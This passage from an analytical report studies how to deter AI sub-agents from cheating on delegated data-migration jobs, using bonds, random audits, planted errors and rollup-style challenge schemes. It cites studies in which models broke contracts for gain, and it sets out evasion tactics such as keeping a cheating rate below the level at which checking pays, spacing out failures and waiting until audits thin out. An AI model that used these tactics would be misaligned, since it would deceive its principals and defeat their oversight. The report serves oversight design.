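Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, uses groups of training cases that look identical but contain different hidden hazards, so no rule based on appearance can solve them all. It also replays each case with and without the check, and credits the check only if it improves the result by more than its cost. With the resulting instructions, Muse Spark and Opus checked every time and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. But both also made unnecessary checks. When the lowest-valued option was unsafe, Opus would have chosen correctly without any of its checks. The method also requires someone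 to know the hidden answers in the training cases.

### Keeping a contract

A sub-agent that understands its incentives may break a promise when it would gain by doing so. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated and carried out catering contracts. A customer and a supplier could exchange proposals for up to 50 rounds. The contract then ran for 11 weeks with no court or bond to enforce it, alternating between payment and production while ingredient prices changed and some deliveries went missing.

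The three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When supplies were very uncertain, many of the deals were poor. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Unless the researchers had suggested such clauses, no contract covered what should happen if something went wrong.

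Sajja and colleagues ran 4,860 games with prepared contracts to measure whether models honour their agreements. In some games, the other party was a program that honoured the contract until the model broke it. Against this program, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of its games as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. This earned it about 6% more than a customer that honoured the contract. As suppliers, Opus broke the contract first in 41.7% of games, Sol in 28.9% and Gemini in 16.1%.

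These breaches were no less common when the contracts were easier, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers', who can also fail because they run short of ingredients.

The initial prompt told the models only to maximise their own payoff. When the researchers forbade them to be the first to break the contract, or told them they would deal with the same party again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, and suppliers earned much less than the program that kept its contracts.

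These results also point to a risk for the sub-agent in the migration. A lead agent that has received the new data set could refuse to pay the $50. The sub-agent's bond does not prevent this, but holding the fee in escrow does.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language models in a group game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Letting players punish one another didn't increase cooperation among models of any size tested, although it does make people contribute more.

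### Paying for a better model

The sub-agent's most profitable shortcut may be to run a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a sub-agent that secretly chooses both its model and the number of tokens it spends. The delegator sees only the accuracy of the work, q, and pays the sub-agent a share α of its value. More tokens improve accuracy, but less and less:

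q = M × (1 − e^(−rx))

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and r is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the sub-agent maximises αq − cx. It therefore keeps spending until one more token would cost more than its share of the improvement, which gives

x = (1/r) × ln(αMr / c)

As the share grows, the sub-agent first buys more tokens from the cheap model. Once the better model becomes more profitable, the sub-agent switches to it and accuracy jumps. The full version also includes the tokens a model uses before it can produce any answer.

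Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, working on mathematics problems. They set the larger model's price per token at four times the smaller one's. The sub-agent should then switch to the larger model when it is paid a share of 36.7%, and the fitted values imply that accuracy rises at that point from about 47% to 70%. A delegator that paid 14%, the best share for the small model, would keep value worth about 37 accuracy points. If it paid 36.7%, it would keep about 45, so the higher share is better for both sides.

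A simple statistical learning program, not a language model, tried different combinations for 2,000 rounds and switched models at 40.9%. Its switching points for most other pairs of models were similarly close to the prediction. When three larger language models made the choice instead, each with a record of its last 20 decisions, they generally moved to the better model as the share rose but used too few tokens. Two of them also chose the expensive model too often when the share was low.

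This contract needs a reliable measure of quality for every job. A fixed cost of measuring quality doesn't change the best share, but it can make hiring the sub-agent unprofitable. In theory, the sub-agent would choose the most efficient model and effort if it paid the delegator a fee in advance and then kept the full value of its work. A sub-agent without money can't pay that fee or post a large bond.

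### How a track record changes checking

A penalty deters a sub-agent only if somebody checks its work, so the sub-agent's incentives depend partly on the lead agent's behaviour. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how much six models check a teammate when each check costs them something.

In Chen's game, four agents each get one part of a password by solving an arithmetic puzzle. To escape, one of them must volunteer the whole password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies. An agent can spend one of its four coins to look at a teammate's puzzle and solve it again. The tested model played three of the agents, and a script that could give wrong answers played the fourth.

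Some models check more than others from the start, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable teammate | After one failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
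| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when the teammate was always right. After a failure in the first game, most checked more than they did with a perfect teammate, but Sonnet's total was the same. Failures after three good games had a clearer effect on the two Claude models, with Opus going from 1.33 to 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet from 2.20 to 2.87.

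The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 47.5% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, up from 7.1% without memory. Opus and Sonnet still spread their checks across the whole team. When a teammate failed twice, the timing mattered. Sonnet aimed 57.3% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in the first two games, but only 23.7% at one that had failed in the first and fifth, although the second failure was more recent. An agent that cheats might attract less attention by spacing out its failures.

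More checking wasn't always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every scenario. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of its deaths occurred because nobody volunteered. That result depends on the rules, which penalize delay heavily. The samples were also small, at five to ten series of games per condition, and the models are no longer the newest.

For the migration, the main danger is that a sub-agent with a good track record can cheat with less risk of being caught. If the lead agent checks 30% of a new sub-agent's jobs, a bond of just over $100 deters the sub-agent from skipping records. If the lead agent then cuts its checks as sharply as GPT-5.1 did, to 4.5% of jobs, the bond would have to exceed $667. A patient sub-agent could do honest work until checks become rare and then start skipping records. The lead agent can prevent this by setting a minimum rate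 of random checks that applies however good the sub-agent's track record is.

### From points to money

In all of these experiments, the models played for points or imaginary money. Other studies describe larger stakes, but these aren't real either. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tells an agent that breaking a purchasing rule may lead to a fine of $2,400 to $7,200, and *Artificial Effort* (2026) offers models payment for correct answers but never pays them.

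Whether stakes are real or imaginary may matter less for a model than for a person, because the model receives both as text in a prompt. If GPT-5.6 Sol follows payoffs that a researcher invents, it will probably also follow those that its owner states. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that some current models can respond to a stated penalty, and that a model can understand a penalty but still prioritize something else.

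These games are much weaker evidence of how often agents will cheat in a market, where the company that owns an agent chooses its model, writes its prompt, and profits from any undetected shortcut. One added instruction made the models in the catering contracts far more honest, and an owner could presumably make them less honest just as easily. A lead agent that hires a stranger's sub-agent therefore can't count on the restraint Fable showed in the laboratory. A real company can also react to a lost bond by replacing its model or leaving the market, and none of these games include those options.

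The lead agent can get better evidence from its own jobs. It could offer similar migrations with different bonds and announced rates of checking, then fully check all of them and compare how many hard records each sub-agent converted. This would measure the combined response of the model and the company behind it. The lead agent would need to repeat the test from time to time, because the company can change the model or its instructions without notice.

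## Why checking fades when cheating is rare

A lead agent that does its own checks can choose how many to do. If it relies on outside checkers, they decide, and a checker will spend $5 on a check only if it expects to win at least $5 from a cheating sub-agent's bond. Its expected winnings depend on how often sub-agents cheat, and sub-agents cheat less when they expect checks. This circular problem is called the verifier's dilemma. When nobody cheats, checkers lose money and have reason to stop, which makes cheating profitable.

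### A game with no settled outcome

Suppose a sub-agent with a $150 bond decides whether to skip the hard records, which would save it $30. At the same time, an outside checker decides whether to check the work. A check finds any fault, and the checker then receives the whole bond. The sub-agent keeps the $30 even if it is caught. The table compares each outcome with the case where the sub-agent works honestly and the checker doesn't check.

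| | Sub-agent skips the hard records | Sub-agent does the full job |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker checks** | Checker gains $145, sub-agent loses $120 | Checker loses $5, sub-agent gains nothing |
| **Checker doesn't check** | Checker gains nothing, sub-agent gains $30 | Neither gains anything |

In every cell, either the checker or the sub-agent would do better by switching. If the checker always checks, the sub-agent should do the full job. The checker is then wasting $5 and should stop. Once it stops, the sub-agent gains by skipping work, which makes checking profitable again. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium in which each party always makes the same choice).

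The bottom row shows that honest work isn't strictly dominant. Honest work combined with active checking isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because the checker would save $5 by stopping. Shi and Joo argue that a checker gives up a profit when it lets an error pass, but the checker has to spend the $5 before it knows whether there is an error.

Checking fades only because it has a cost. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) first assumes that checking is free. The checker then challenges every false result and no correct one, so the other party's best choice is to be honest. Even a small cost of checking makes this outcome unstable.

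### How often each side cheats and checks

The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides vary their choices. Let C be the cost of a check, B the bond and G the sub-agent's saving. If the sub-agent cheats with probability p, a check earns pB on average and costs C. The checker is willing to check some jobs and ignore others only if these amounts are equal, so

p = C / B

If the checker checks with probability a, cheating costs the sub-agent aB on average and saves it G. The sub-agent is indifferent when

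a = G / B

With a $150 bond, the sub-agent cheats on 3.3% of jobs and the checker checks 20% of all jobs. The checker therefore misses 80% of the faults, and 2.7% of all results are wrong but pass. With a $600 bond, the sub-agent cheats on 0.8% of jobs and the checker checks 5%, so 0.8% of all results are wrong but pass.

This can happen without anyone choosing at random. In a large market, one sub-agent in thirty might always cheat while the others never do. If cheating became more common, checking would become profitable and more checkers would join, and if it became rarer, some would leave. The rates of cheating and checking could also keep rising and falling, because checkers need time to notice a change.

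The next table shows what would happen over 10,000 migrations with different bonds.

| Bond | Jobs checked | Faulty results | Faults caught | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 5,000 | 833 | 417 | 417 |
| $150 | 2,000 | 333 | 67 | 267 |
| $600 | 500 | 83 | 4 | 79 |
| $3,000 | 100 | 17 | 0.2 | 16.5 |

A larger bond reduces both cheating and checking. The share of jobs in which a fault passes is (C / B) × (1 − G / B), which approaches zero as the bond grows but never reaches it. The share of jobs in which a fault is caught is CG / B², which shrinks much faster. Raising the bond from $150 to $600 divides the number of caught faults by 16 but the number of faults that pass by only about 3.4. A market can therefore look almost free of cheating while a noticeable number of faults still get through.

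When the bond is below $60, raising it lets more faults pass, because checking falls faster than cheating. With a $31 bond, checkers look at nearly every job, and only 0.5% of results are wrong and still pass. But 16% of all migrations are faulty, and the lead agent must have most of them redone.

With a $150 bond, undetected faults cost the lead agent an average of $10.67 per job, more than twice the $5 it would pay to check every job itself. The bond has to exceed about $367 before this loss falls below $5. Outside checkers save the lead agent money only if sub-agents can afford a bond of that size.

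The saving G doesn't affect how often the sub-agent cheats. If skipping saved $60 instead of $30, the sub-agent would cheat just as often, but the checker would check twice as often. Lowering the cost C of a check reduces cheating without changing how often the checker checks. With a program that checks a migration for 5 cents, a $150 bond would bring cheating down from one job in 30 to one in 3,000. With $5 checks, the lead agent would need a $15,000 bond to get the same result.

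In equilibrium, the chance of an error, P_e, depends on how much checking happens, whereas Shi and Joo treat it as fixed in the falsification condition, B > F / P_e. If the bond B is larger than the condition requires, checking is profitable, so checkers arrive and sub-agents cheat less. P_e then falls until B equals F / P_e, at which point checkers only break even.

### Honest mistakes and patient cheats

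So far, we have assumed that every fault is deliberate. If honest sub-agents made mistakes on 5% of migrations, a $150 bond would keep checking profitable even if nobody cheated, and skipping would no longer pay.

This stops working once honest mistakes fall below 3.3%. Checkers then lose money unless some sub-agents also cheat, so cheating rises until 3.3% of results are faulty. If honest mistakes fell from 3% to 1%, cheating would rise from 0.3% to 2.3%. This assumes that enough sub-agents are willing to cheat when it pays. Shi and Joo expect better models to help their protocol. Better models will help if they make checks cheaper, but more reliable sub-agents also leave checkers with fewer honest mistakes to find.

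At equilibrium, cheating earns a sub-agent nothing on average, but a sub-agent with a long-term plan can do better. Conway, So and colleagues (2024) point out in *opML* that if the cheating rate stays just below the level at which checking pays, a rational checker never checks. With a $150 bond, a sub-agent known to cheat on 3% of jobs would never lose its bond. It would gain an average of 90 cents per job, and none of its faults would be caught.

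The opML system runs AI models outside a blockchain and accepts the results unless somebody challenges them. Its checkers rerun the model, so checking costs as much as honest work. If a false result brings the worker a benefit b on top of the saved computing cost C, and the worker's bond is S, the checker checks with probability (b + C) / (b + S). (The denominator is misprinted in the theorem, but the proof gives this formula.) If a run costs $1, the bond is $100, the challenger receives all of it and there are no other gains or losses, the worker cheats on 1% of jobs and the checker reruns 1%.

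Landis also lets the checker challenge without looking. In Landis's example, the worker and checker post equal bonds, and a successful challenger gets half of the worker's. Looking costs 1/24 of a bond, and a successful cheat gains 24 bonds. In Landis's solution, the worker cheats about 30% of the time. This isn't an equilibrium, because at that rate the checker would do better to look every time. Solving the example again gives an equilibrium in which the worker cheats one time in 12 and the checker fails to look one time in 25. The checker never challenges blindly, because it would lose its own bond 11 times out of 12. Landis's main conclusion still holds, since the worker doesn't always behave honestly.

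### A cheat that loses its gain

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyses the same problem for optimistic rollups, blockchain systems that accept results unless somebody challenges them. In the model, a cheater who is caught loses both the gain from cheating and the bond, and a checker who lets a false claim pass also takes a loss.

They write R for the bond, U for the gain from an undetected false claim and L for the checker's loss. The equilibrium rates are:

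- **False claims:** C / (R + L)
- **Checks:** U / (R + U)
- **False claims that pass:** CR / ((R + L)(R + U))

For the migration with a $150 bond and no loss for the checker, taking back the sub-agent's $30 reduces the share of jobs checked from 20% to 16.7%. The sub-agent has more to lose, so fewer checks are enough to make it indifferent between cheating and doing the work. It still cheats on 3.3% of jobs, so slightly more faults pass, 2.8% instead of 2.7%. In this model, taking back the $30 therefore doesn't improve the lead agent's results.

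The loss L makes a bigger difference, because a checker that would bear the loss has reason to check at a lower rate of cheating than one that only earns the reward. If the lead agent does the checking, it receives the bond when it finds a fault and loses $400 when a fault gets through. Checking then becomes worthwhile once the sub-agent cheats on 5 / (150 + 400), or 0.9%, of jobs, if we ignore the cost of redoing the work. If the sub-agent keeps its saving, as in the first table, 0.7% of results are wrong and pass, compared with 2.7% when a stranger checks.

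### When more checkers means more cheating

Mamageishvili and Felten find that twelve checkers are less safe than one when all of them respond only to money. In their model, the checkers who find a false claim share the bond equally, so each expects a smaller reward when others are also checking. Each therefore checks less often, and the chance that at least one checks stays at U / (R + U), however many there are. But false claims have to become more common before checking is worthwhile, because the expected reward is smaller.

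Their example uses amounts they consider realistic for a rollup. A check costs $1, a successful false claim steals $1 billion, the bond is $1 million, and each checker loses $100,000 if a false claim passes. The table gives the results of their formulas, assuming a checker that didn't check loses nothing if another checker catches the false claim.

| Checkers | Chance that each one checks | False claims | False claims that pass |
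|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 per million | 0.9 per billion |
| 12 | 43.8% | 5.3 per million | 5.2 per billion |
| 12, with two unexpectedly offline | 43.8% | 5.3 per million | 17 per billion |

For twelve checkers, the paper gives a failure rate of about 3.4 per million when all are online and 0.34 per million when two are offline. These can't both be right, because that would mean losing two checkers makes the system ten times safer. The first figure seems to come from multiplying the rate of false claims by the chance that somebody checks, instead of the chance that nobody does. It also uses a rate of 3.4 false claims per million, while the paper's table gives 5.3.

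With the corrected figures, a false claim is still almost six times as likely to pass with twelve checkers as with one. The advantage of twelve is that checking continues when some go offline. If the only checker goes offline without anyone noticing, the failure rate rises about a thousandfold, whereas losing two of twelve roughly triples it.

The effect is much smaller for the migration. If twelve strangers watch for a $150 bond, sub-agents cheat on 3.7% of jobs instead of 3.3%, and 2.9% instead of 2.7% of results are wrong but pass. Each stranger checks less than 2% of jobs, so two rarely have to share a bond. The lead agent can accept this small increase to avoid depending on a single checker.

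A system may also pay only the first successful challenger. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) show in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* that if every checker looks and chance decides which one wins, the reward must cover all their checking costs plus the winner's cost of pursuing the dispute. Even if a migration is certain to be faulty, a $150 reward can support at most 30 checkers who each spend $5. Sharing the reward removes the race to be first, but the total must still cover everyone's costs.

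The race is worse for honest checkers if the cheat enters it by challenging itself from a second account, as Lee describes in *Hollow Victory* (2025). If the cheat wins, the honest checker isn't paid for its work. With a $150 bond, a checker that expects to lose half of these races breaks even only if 6.7% of migrations are cheated, twice the rate it would otherwise need.

### Optimistic rollups

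Optimistic rollups have used bonds and challenges where large sums of money are at stake. Because the main Ethereum blockchain is slow and expensive, a rollup processes transactions elsewhere and regularly posts a summary of the results there. According to *Optimistic Rollups*, a guide on Ethereum's website, the party that posts a result puts up a bond, and others have about seven days to challenge it. Ethereum settles disputes, like the referee in refereed delegation, so one honest participant is enough to stop a false result. A successful challenger receives part of the loser's bond and the system destroys the rest.

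According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the three largest of these systems, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured more than $30 billion in February 2025. If their record showed that bonds and rewards keep people honest, it would strongly support Shi and Joo.

Rollups have only a short record of open challenges. Landis wrote in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma had not yet become a practical problem because rollups did not yet let outsiders produce results. BlockEden.xyz (2026) dates the start of open challenges on Optimism's main network to 10 June 2024. Arbitrum followed in early 2025 with a dispute system called BoLD. Until then, only approved validators could post or challenge results there.

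A public count of disputes over real money is hard to find. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* demonstrates a dispute by replaying real events, but they come from a test network. Faults in the dispute systems themselves are better documented. *Real-World OP Fault-Proof Vulnerabilities & Fixes*, by the blockchain auditing company Hacken, describes five faults that auditors and researchers discovered in Optimism's system in 2024 and 2025. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* reports that an audit in January 2026 found more faults in a backup system, and that developers fixed them before making them public. In these cases, people whose job was to look for faults found them before an attacker used them.

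### What a quiet record can show

Even a complete record with no successful challenges would be hard to interpret. It could mean that thousands of people check every result and nobody dares to cheat, or that nobody is checking and nobody has tried to cheat yet. The record would look the same in both cases until the first serious attack. Optimism's challenger program takes no action when it agrees with a result, so those checks leave no trace.

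Arbitrum, Mamageishvili and Felten's example, posts a result about once an hour. At the rates in their model, a false claim would appear about once in 125 years with one checker and once in 22 years with twelve. A few years without a challenge would therefore be normal even if the model were exactly right.

The real rewards differ from those in the model. Arbitrum requires a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, to post a result. That was worth about $9.2 million at the price in its documentation. Lee reports that Arbitrum guarantees the winner of a dispute only 1% of the confiscated money, although its governing body can award more. If a check costs $1 and the reward is 1% of that bond, someone who checks only for the reward breaks even at about one false claim in ten years, and few people would run a computer that long on those terms.

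People probably check anyway. Every Arbitrum node (a computer that follows the network) looks for false results by default, at no cost beyond running the node, and people also run nodes for other purposes, such as trading or reading the network's data. Users with money on the network could lose it if a false result passes, so their L in Mamageishvili and Felten's formula is large.

None of these reasons is a reward for finding errors. Arbitrum states that its protocol doesn't pay anyone for validating, and cites the verifier's dilemma as a known problem. A proposal to its governing body, published on Goverland, warned that without an economic incentive nobody might act as the first honest party, and appointed the Arbitrum Foundation to post results. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that dispute systems generally assume at least one diligent validator is ready to start a dispute.

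Other safeguards also discourage attacks. The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* reports that a Security Council can return Optimism's system to approved participants if something goes wrong, so a thief would have to get past both the council and the checkers. Base now accepts a proposed result only with a proof from protected hardware, so an ordinary false claim should fail before anyone needs to challenge it.

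On some rollups, a lack of challenges is no evidence that the results are correct. In October 2026, L2BEAT's *BOB*, a page from a site that tracks rollups, listed about $75 million on a network whose dispute system relied on outdated software and couldn't resolve disputes correctly. Only approved participants could challenge a result, and the required bond was zero.

The rollups therefore show that a system can hold billions of dollars while relying on somebody to object to false results, but not that people check because they might win a bond. The migration lacks most of the rollups' other protections. A stranger has no money in the customer records and no reason to process them except to look for errors.

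A successful theft from a rollup would also be hard to miss, because somebody's money would be gone, but customer records lost in a migration could go unnoticed for months. If nobody challenges work in a market for migrations, the sub-agents may therefore be honest, or they may be cheating constantly without anyone checking.

The lead agent needs to know how many jobs somebody checked. If checkers examined 2,000 out of 10,000 migrations at random and found no faults, the sub-agents are probably very reliable. If nobody kept a record of the checks, the lead agent can fully check a random sample itself. If it finds no faults in a hundred checks, which cost $500, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3%. These results apply only to past work, since sub-agents may start to cheat when the checks stop.

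## Paying checkers who usually find nothing

A bounty pays checkers only when they find an error, so it attracts few of them once errors are rare. With a $150 bond, strangers would check a fifth of the migrations, and sub-agents would still cheat on one in thirty. To reduce cheating further, somebody has to pay for checks that find nothing and know that those checks took place. The remedies below are ordered by how much the lead agent relies on the checker, starting with checks it does itself.

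### Audits the lead agent can't skip

Suppose the lead agent checks a random 21% of migrations and takes the $150 bond whenever it finds a fault. A sub-agent that skips the hard records saves $30 but loses an average of 0.21 × $150 = $31.50, so cheating no longer pays, provided each job has its own full bond. The checks cost the lead agent an average of 0.21 × $5 = $1.05 per migration.

The hard part is to keep checking after a thousand clean migrations, when the next check looks like a waste of $5. A lead agent that decides each time whether to check would stop, and a sub-agent that expects this would start to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses the case where the inspector can announce a rate of inspection and has to keep to it. The other party then complies every time, even though the same rate leaves it indifferent between complying and cheating in the ordinary game, where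 there is no binding announcement. The inspector could always break the tie by inspecting slightly more often.

Commitment is also cheaper for the lead agent. Without it, sub-agents cheat on about 0.9% of jobs when the lead agent does the checking, and checks and losses together cost $3.64 per migration. In practice the lead agent needs to check somewhat more than 20% of jobs, because it doesn't know exactly how much a sub-agent saves by cheating. Checking 30% costs $1.50 per migration and deters any shortcut worth less than $45.

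A promise of audits made in the job description isn't a commitment, since the sub-agent can't see whether the lead agent keeps it. A regular buyer can build a reputation by publishing the result of every check. A one-time buyer needs a marketplace or an automatic contract to run the random draw for audits. For example, the lead agent could publish the hash of a secret number before the job starts, and the sub-agent could add its own number when it commits to its result. The two numbers together would decide whether an audit happens, so neither side could control the outcome. The lead agent would have to deposit the money for audits in advance and wouldn't get it back if it skipped one.

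The contract still provides no way to tell whether an auditor who reports "no errors" has opened the data. If the lead agent hires a stranger to do the audits, the stranger, rather than the lead agent, faces the verifier's dilemma.

### Planted errors

One way to find out whether checkers look is to plant errors for them to find. Mamageishvili and Felten note that checkers will always check if false results appear more often than the break-even rate. A cheat would lose money by producing false results that often, but whoever runs the system can plant them. If a check costs $5 and the prize for finding an error is $150, planted errors have to appear in at least 3.3% of jobs.

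Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, built a whole protocol on this idea. Their system, Truebit, hands large computations to workers outside the Ethereum blockchain. They first considered paying people to check, but this gives nobody a reason to check properly. A reward for finding errors works only if checkers expect errors to exist, so Truebit makes sure that they do:

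1. A worker that wants jobs chooses a secret random number and publishes its hash.
2. A customer posts a task and pays the worker's fee plus a tax, which goes into a prize fund.
3. A lottery picks the worker. It computes the answer and publishes two hashes, one for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer.
4. Ethereum adds its next block of transactions. The hash of that block and the worker's secret number together determine whether the worker has to submit an error, which happens about once in a thousand tasks.
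5. The worker names one of its two hashes as its answer. It names the wrong one if the error is forced and the correct one otherwise.
6. Checkers do the computation themselves and commit in secret to challenging the answer or leaving it alone.
7. After the deadline, the worker reveals its secret number. If the error was forced, the challengers win a jackpot and the worker reveals the correct answer, so the customer still gets it. Any other challenge leads to a dispute over single steps, as in refereed delegation.

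The order of the steps prevents the customer from designing a task around a forced error, the worker from volunteering only for tasks that have one, and checkers from saving their effort for those tasks.

A checker breaks even when the chance of a planted error times the prize for finding it equals the cost of a check. At Truebit's rate of one planted error in 1,000 tasks, a $5 check needs a $5,000 prize. The lead agent pays each checker an average of $5 per task whether it plants many errors with small prizes or few with large ones. Planting fewer errors spoils fewer jobs but makes a checker's income erratic. At one error in 1,000, a diligent checker has a 37% chance of finding nothing in its first 1,000 checks.

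The lead agent could check every migration itself for $5 each, so planted errors are useful mainly when it can't do that or when it combines them with random audits. It could open a random 21% of finished migrations to outside checkers and plant errors in one in thirty of those. Over 10,000 migrations, that would take 2,100 checks, 70 planted errors and $10,500 in prizes, which again comes to $1.05 per migration. The lead agent could also fine checkers that miss a planted error, and then plant fewer errors. But checkers won't take part if they earn less than $5 per check on average, so the lead agent would have to make up the difference with a fee.

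Truebit is far more expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, which would be $250 to $2,500 on a $50 job. Truebit's checkers repeat the whole computation, and the design aims for several per task. In one calculation, the tax pays for six checkers per task and an attacker holds a sixth of the checkers' deposits. If the honest checkers choose tasks at random, at least one examines a given false result more than 99% of the time.

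The jackpot also halves with each additional challenger, so nobody gains by challenging under several names. With a $150 prize, two challengers would share $75. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect the worker, who knows about the forced error, to claim a share too. An honest checker would then receive $37.50, and errors would have to appear in 13.3% of tasks to cover a $5 check. The lead agent can keep the worker from claiming a share by planting the errors itself. An attacker can also exploit the halving rule by challenging one forced error a hundred times, which reduces the prize to almost nothing and may drive honest checkers away before the attacker submits a false result.

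### Whether checkers can spot the planted errors

If checkers can recognise planted errors, they can collect the prizes and ignore everything else. In Truebit, checkers see only the hash of an answer and can't tell from it whether the answer is wrong. They have to compute the correct answer themselves and compare the hashes.

That doesn't work for a $5 check of the migration, because the checker has to see the new data set. If the lead agent always plants an error by deleting ten rows, checkers will learn to count rows and miss an altered invoice. Malenfant's experiment, in which Muse Spark learned where the hazards were instead of looking for them, suggests that language models would find such a pattern quickly. So the planted errors should resemble real ones. The lead agent could reuse faults from earlier jobs, or have a cheap model convert the records and leave out the hard ones.

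It is just as harmful for checkers to know that a task contains *no* planted error, because they can then skip it. In one attack on Truebit, the worker publishes its secret number early to prove that no error is forced. Truebit responds by giving half of the worker's deposit to anyone who reports the leak, destroying the other half and assigning the task to a new worker. In another attack, a worker with a forced error submits two wrong answers. Checkers would win the jackpot for challenging the first but nothing for challenging the second, so the second might be accepted. Under the revised rules, checkers must choose which of the two hashes to challenge before they know which one the worker has named.

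For the migration, the lead agent can publish the hash of its list of planted errors in advance, put the prizes in escrow and reveal the list when the challenge window closes. Checkers can then confirm that the prizes existed. The list also identifies which errors were planted, so that honest sub-agents don't lose their bonds over them and nobody uses the damaged copies.

### Proof that a checker did the work

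Mamageishvili and Felten's second scheme pays checkers without planting anything. The worker keeps its answer hidden at first. Each checker computes the answer and combines it with a secret it shares with the worker. If the hash of the combination falls below a threshold, the checker must post a short message. Otherwise it must stay silent. A checker that hasn't computed the answer can't know which to do, and it loses its deposit if it guesses wrong.

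Let P be the chance that a checker has to post, p the payment for posting correctly, c the cost of posting, L the deposit and C the cost of a check. Checking is better than not checking if

P > C / (p − c + L)

With a $101 payment, a $1 posting cost and a $100 deposit, P must exceed 2.5%. But at 2.5% the checker would earn only $2.50 for $5 of work. The checker breaks even when P is 5%, which costs the lead agent $5.05 per job. Larger, rarer payments bring that cost closer to $5 but never below it, and the checker also needs compensation for the money it has locked up.

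*Looking for Attention* proposes a simpler test for rollups. A contract occasionally picks one checker, who has to supply the two values the worker used to compute the published hash of its result. If the checker's values don't match, a dispute begins, so the test can also expose a false result. In the paper's model, honest work and constant checking are stable with penalties under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of rounds. Those figures suit cheap checks, because the average penalty per round is small. If 1% of rounds test one of ten checkers, a $1,000 penalty costs an idle checker an average of $1 per round, which is too little to justify a $5 check.

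All these tests require an answer that the checker can't copy. A sub-agent's finished data set is public, so the lead agent would have to ask for something that only a check produces, such as the hash of every customer's billing total under both data sets. Even that would show only that the checker had calculated the totals, not that it had compared them.

Checkers can also share their work. *Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) gives each checker a personal lottery ticket computed from its secret key and a record of the computation. Other checkers can challenge a false ticket. The prize has to exceed the cost of the check divided by the chance of winning, so a $5 check with a 5% chance of winning needs a prize of more than $100. The paper proves that honest checking is the only equilibrium if checkers act alone, but not if they can sign binding contracts with one another.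 They could then agree on the same made-up record and collect the prizes without doing the work. To counter this, Sheng and colleagues offer a secret reward to any member of the group who reports the agreement. They ran the system on a test network with ten operators watching two rollups.

The whistleblower reward doesn't help if all the checkers belong to one operator, who can do the work once and claim under many names. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, calculate how many independent operators a reward can support. If the total reward doesn't fall as more names join, an equilibrium with one name per operator is possible only if the number of operators, A, satisfies

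A ≤ 1 + 2d / c

Here c is the cost of doing the computation once and d is the extra cost of each name. If extra names are cheap, an existing operator can add one for less than a newcomer would pay to start. On Arbitrum, Anchuri and colleagues put c at $1.00 and d at $0.91 per hour, which supports only two operators. A longer proof for each name would raise the limit to 29 operators, but by the same formula each name would then have to cost at least $14 an hour.

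A reward that falls once enough names have joined can support 30 operators without the longer proof. In one example, 30 operators with one name each share $90 an hour, and each keeps $1.09 after costs. But fifteen operators with two names each is also an equilibrium, and each would keep $3.18.

For the migration, c is $5. If filing a second claim costs 5 cents, a fixed reward supports only one independent checker, however many names are on the list. To get three independent checkers, the lead agent would have to make each name cost at least $5 and pay out at least $30 per job, so it would do better to pay for one check it can trust.

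*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018) proposes dropping the jackpots and paying several workers to do the same task. As a proof of independent execution, each worker mixes a secret number into a hash of every step and submits one of those hashes with its result. A worker that wanted to borrow another's computation would have to reveal its secret to the lender, who could then use it to claim half of the borrower's deposit. If an attacker controls a sixth of the workers, the chance that it controls every worker on a task is less than 2.8% with two workers and less than 0.5% with three.

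Koch and Reitwießner only conjecture that workers can't get around the proof, and they concede that a pool of lazy workers could do more damage than in the original Truebit, where outsiders have a reason to double-check. The method suits computations that nobody can check with less work than repeating them, so it doesn't suit the migration.

### Subsidised challengers

The simplest remedy is to pay some challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit, as Shi and Joo suggest. Paying a challenger to check every migration costs $5 per job, and paying one to check a random 21% costs an average of $1.05 per job.

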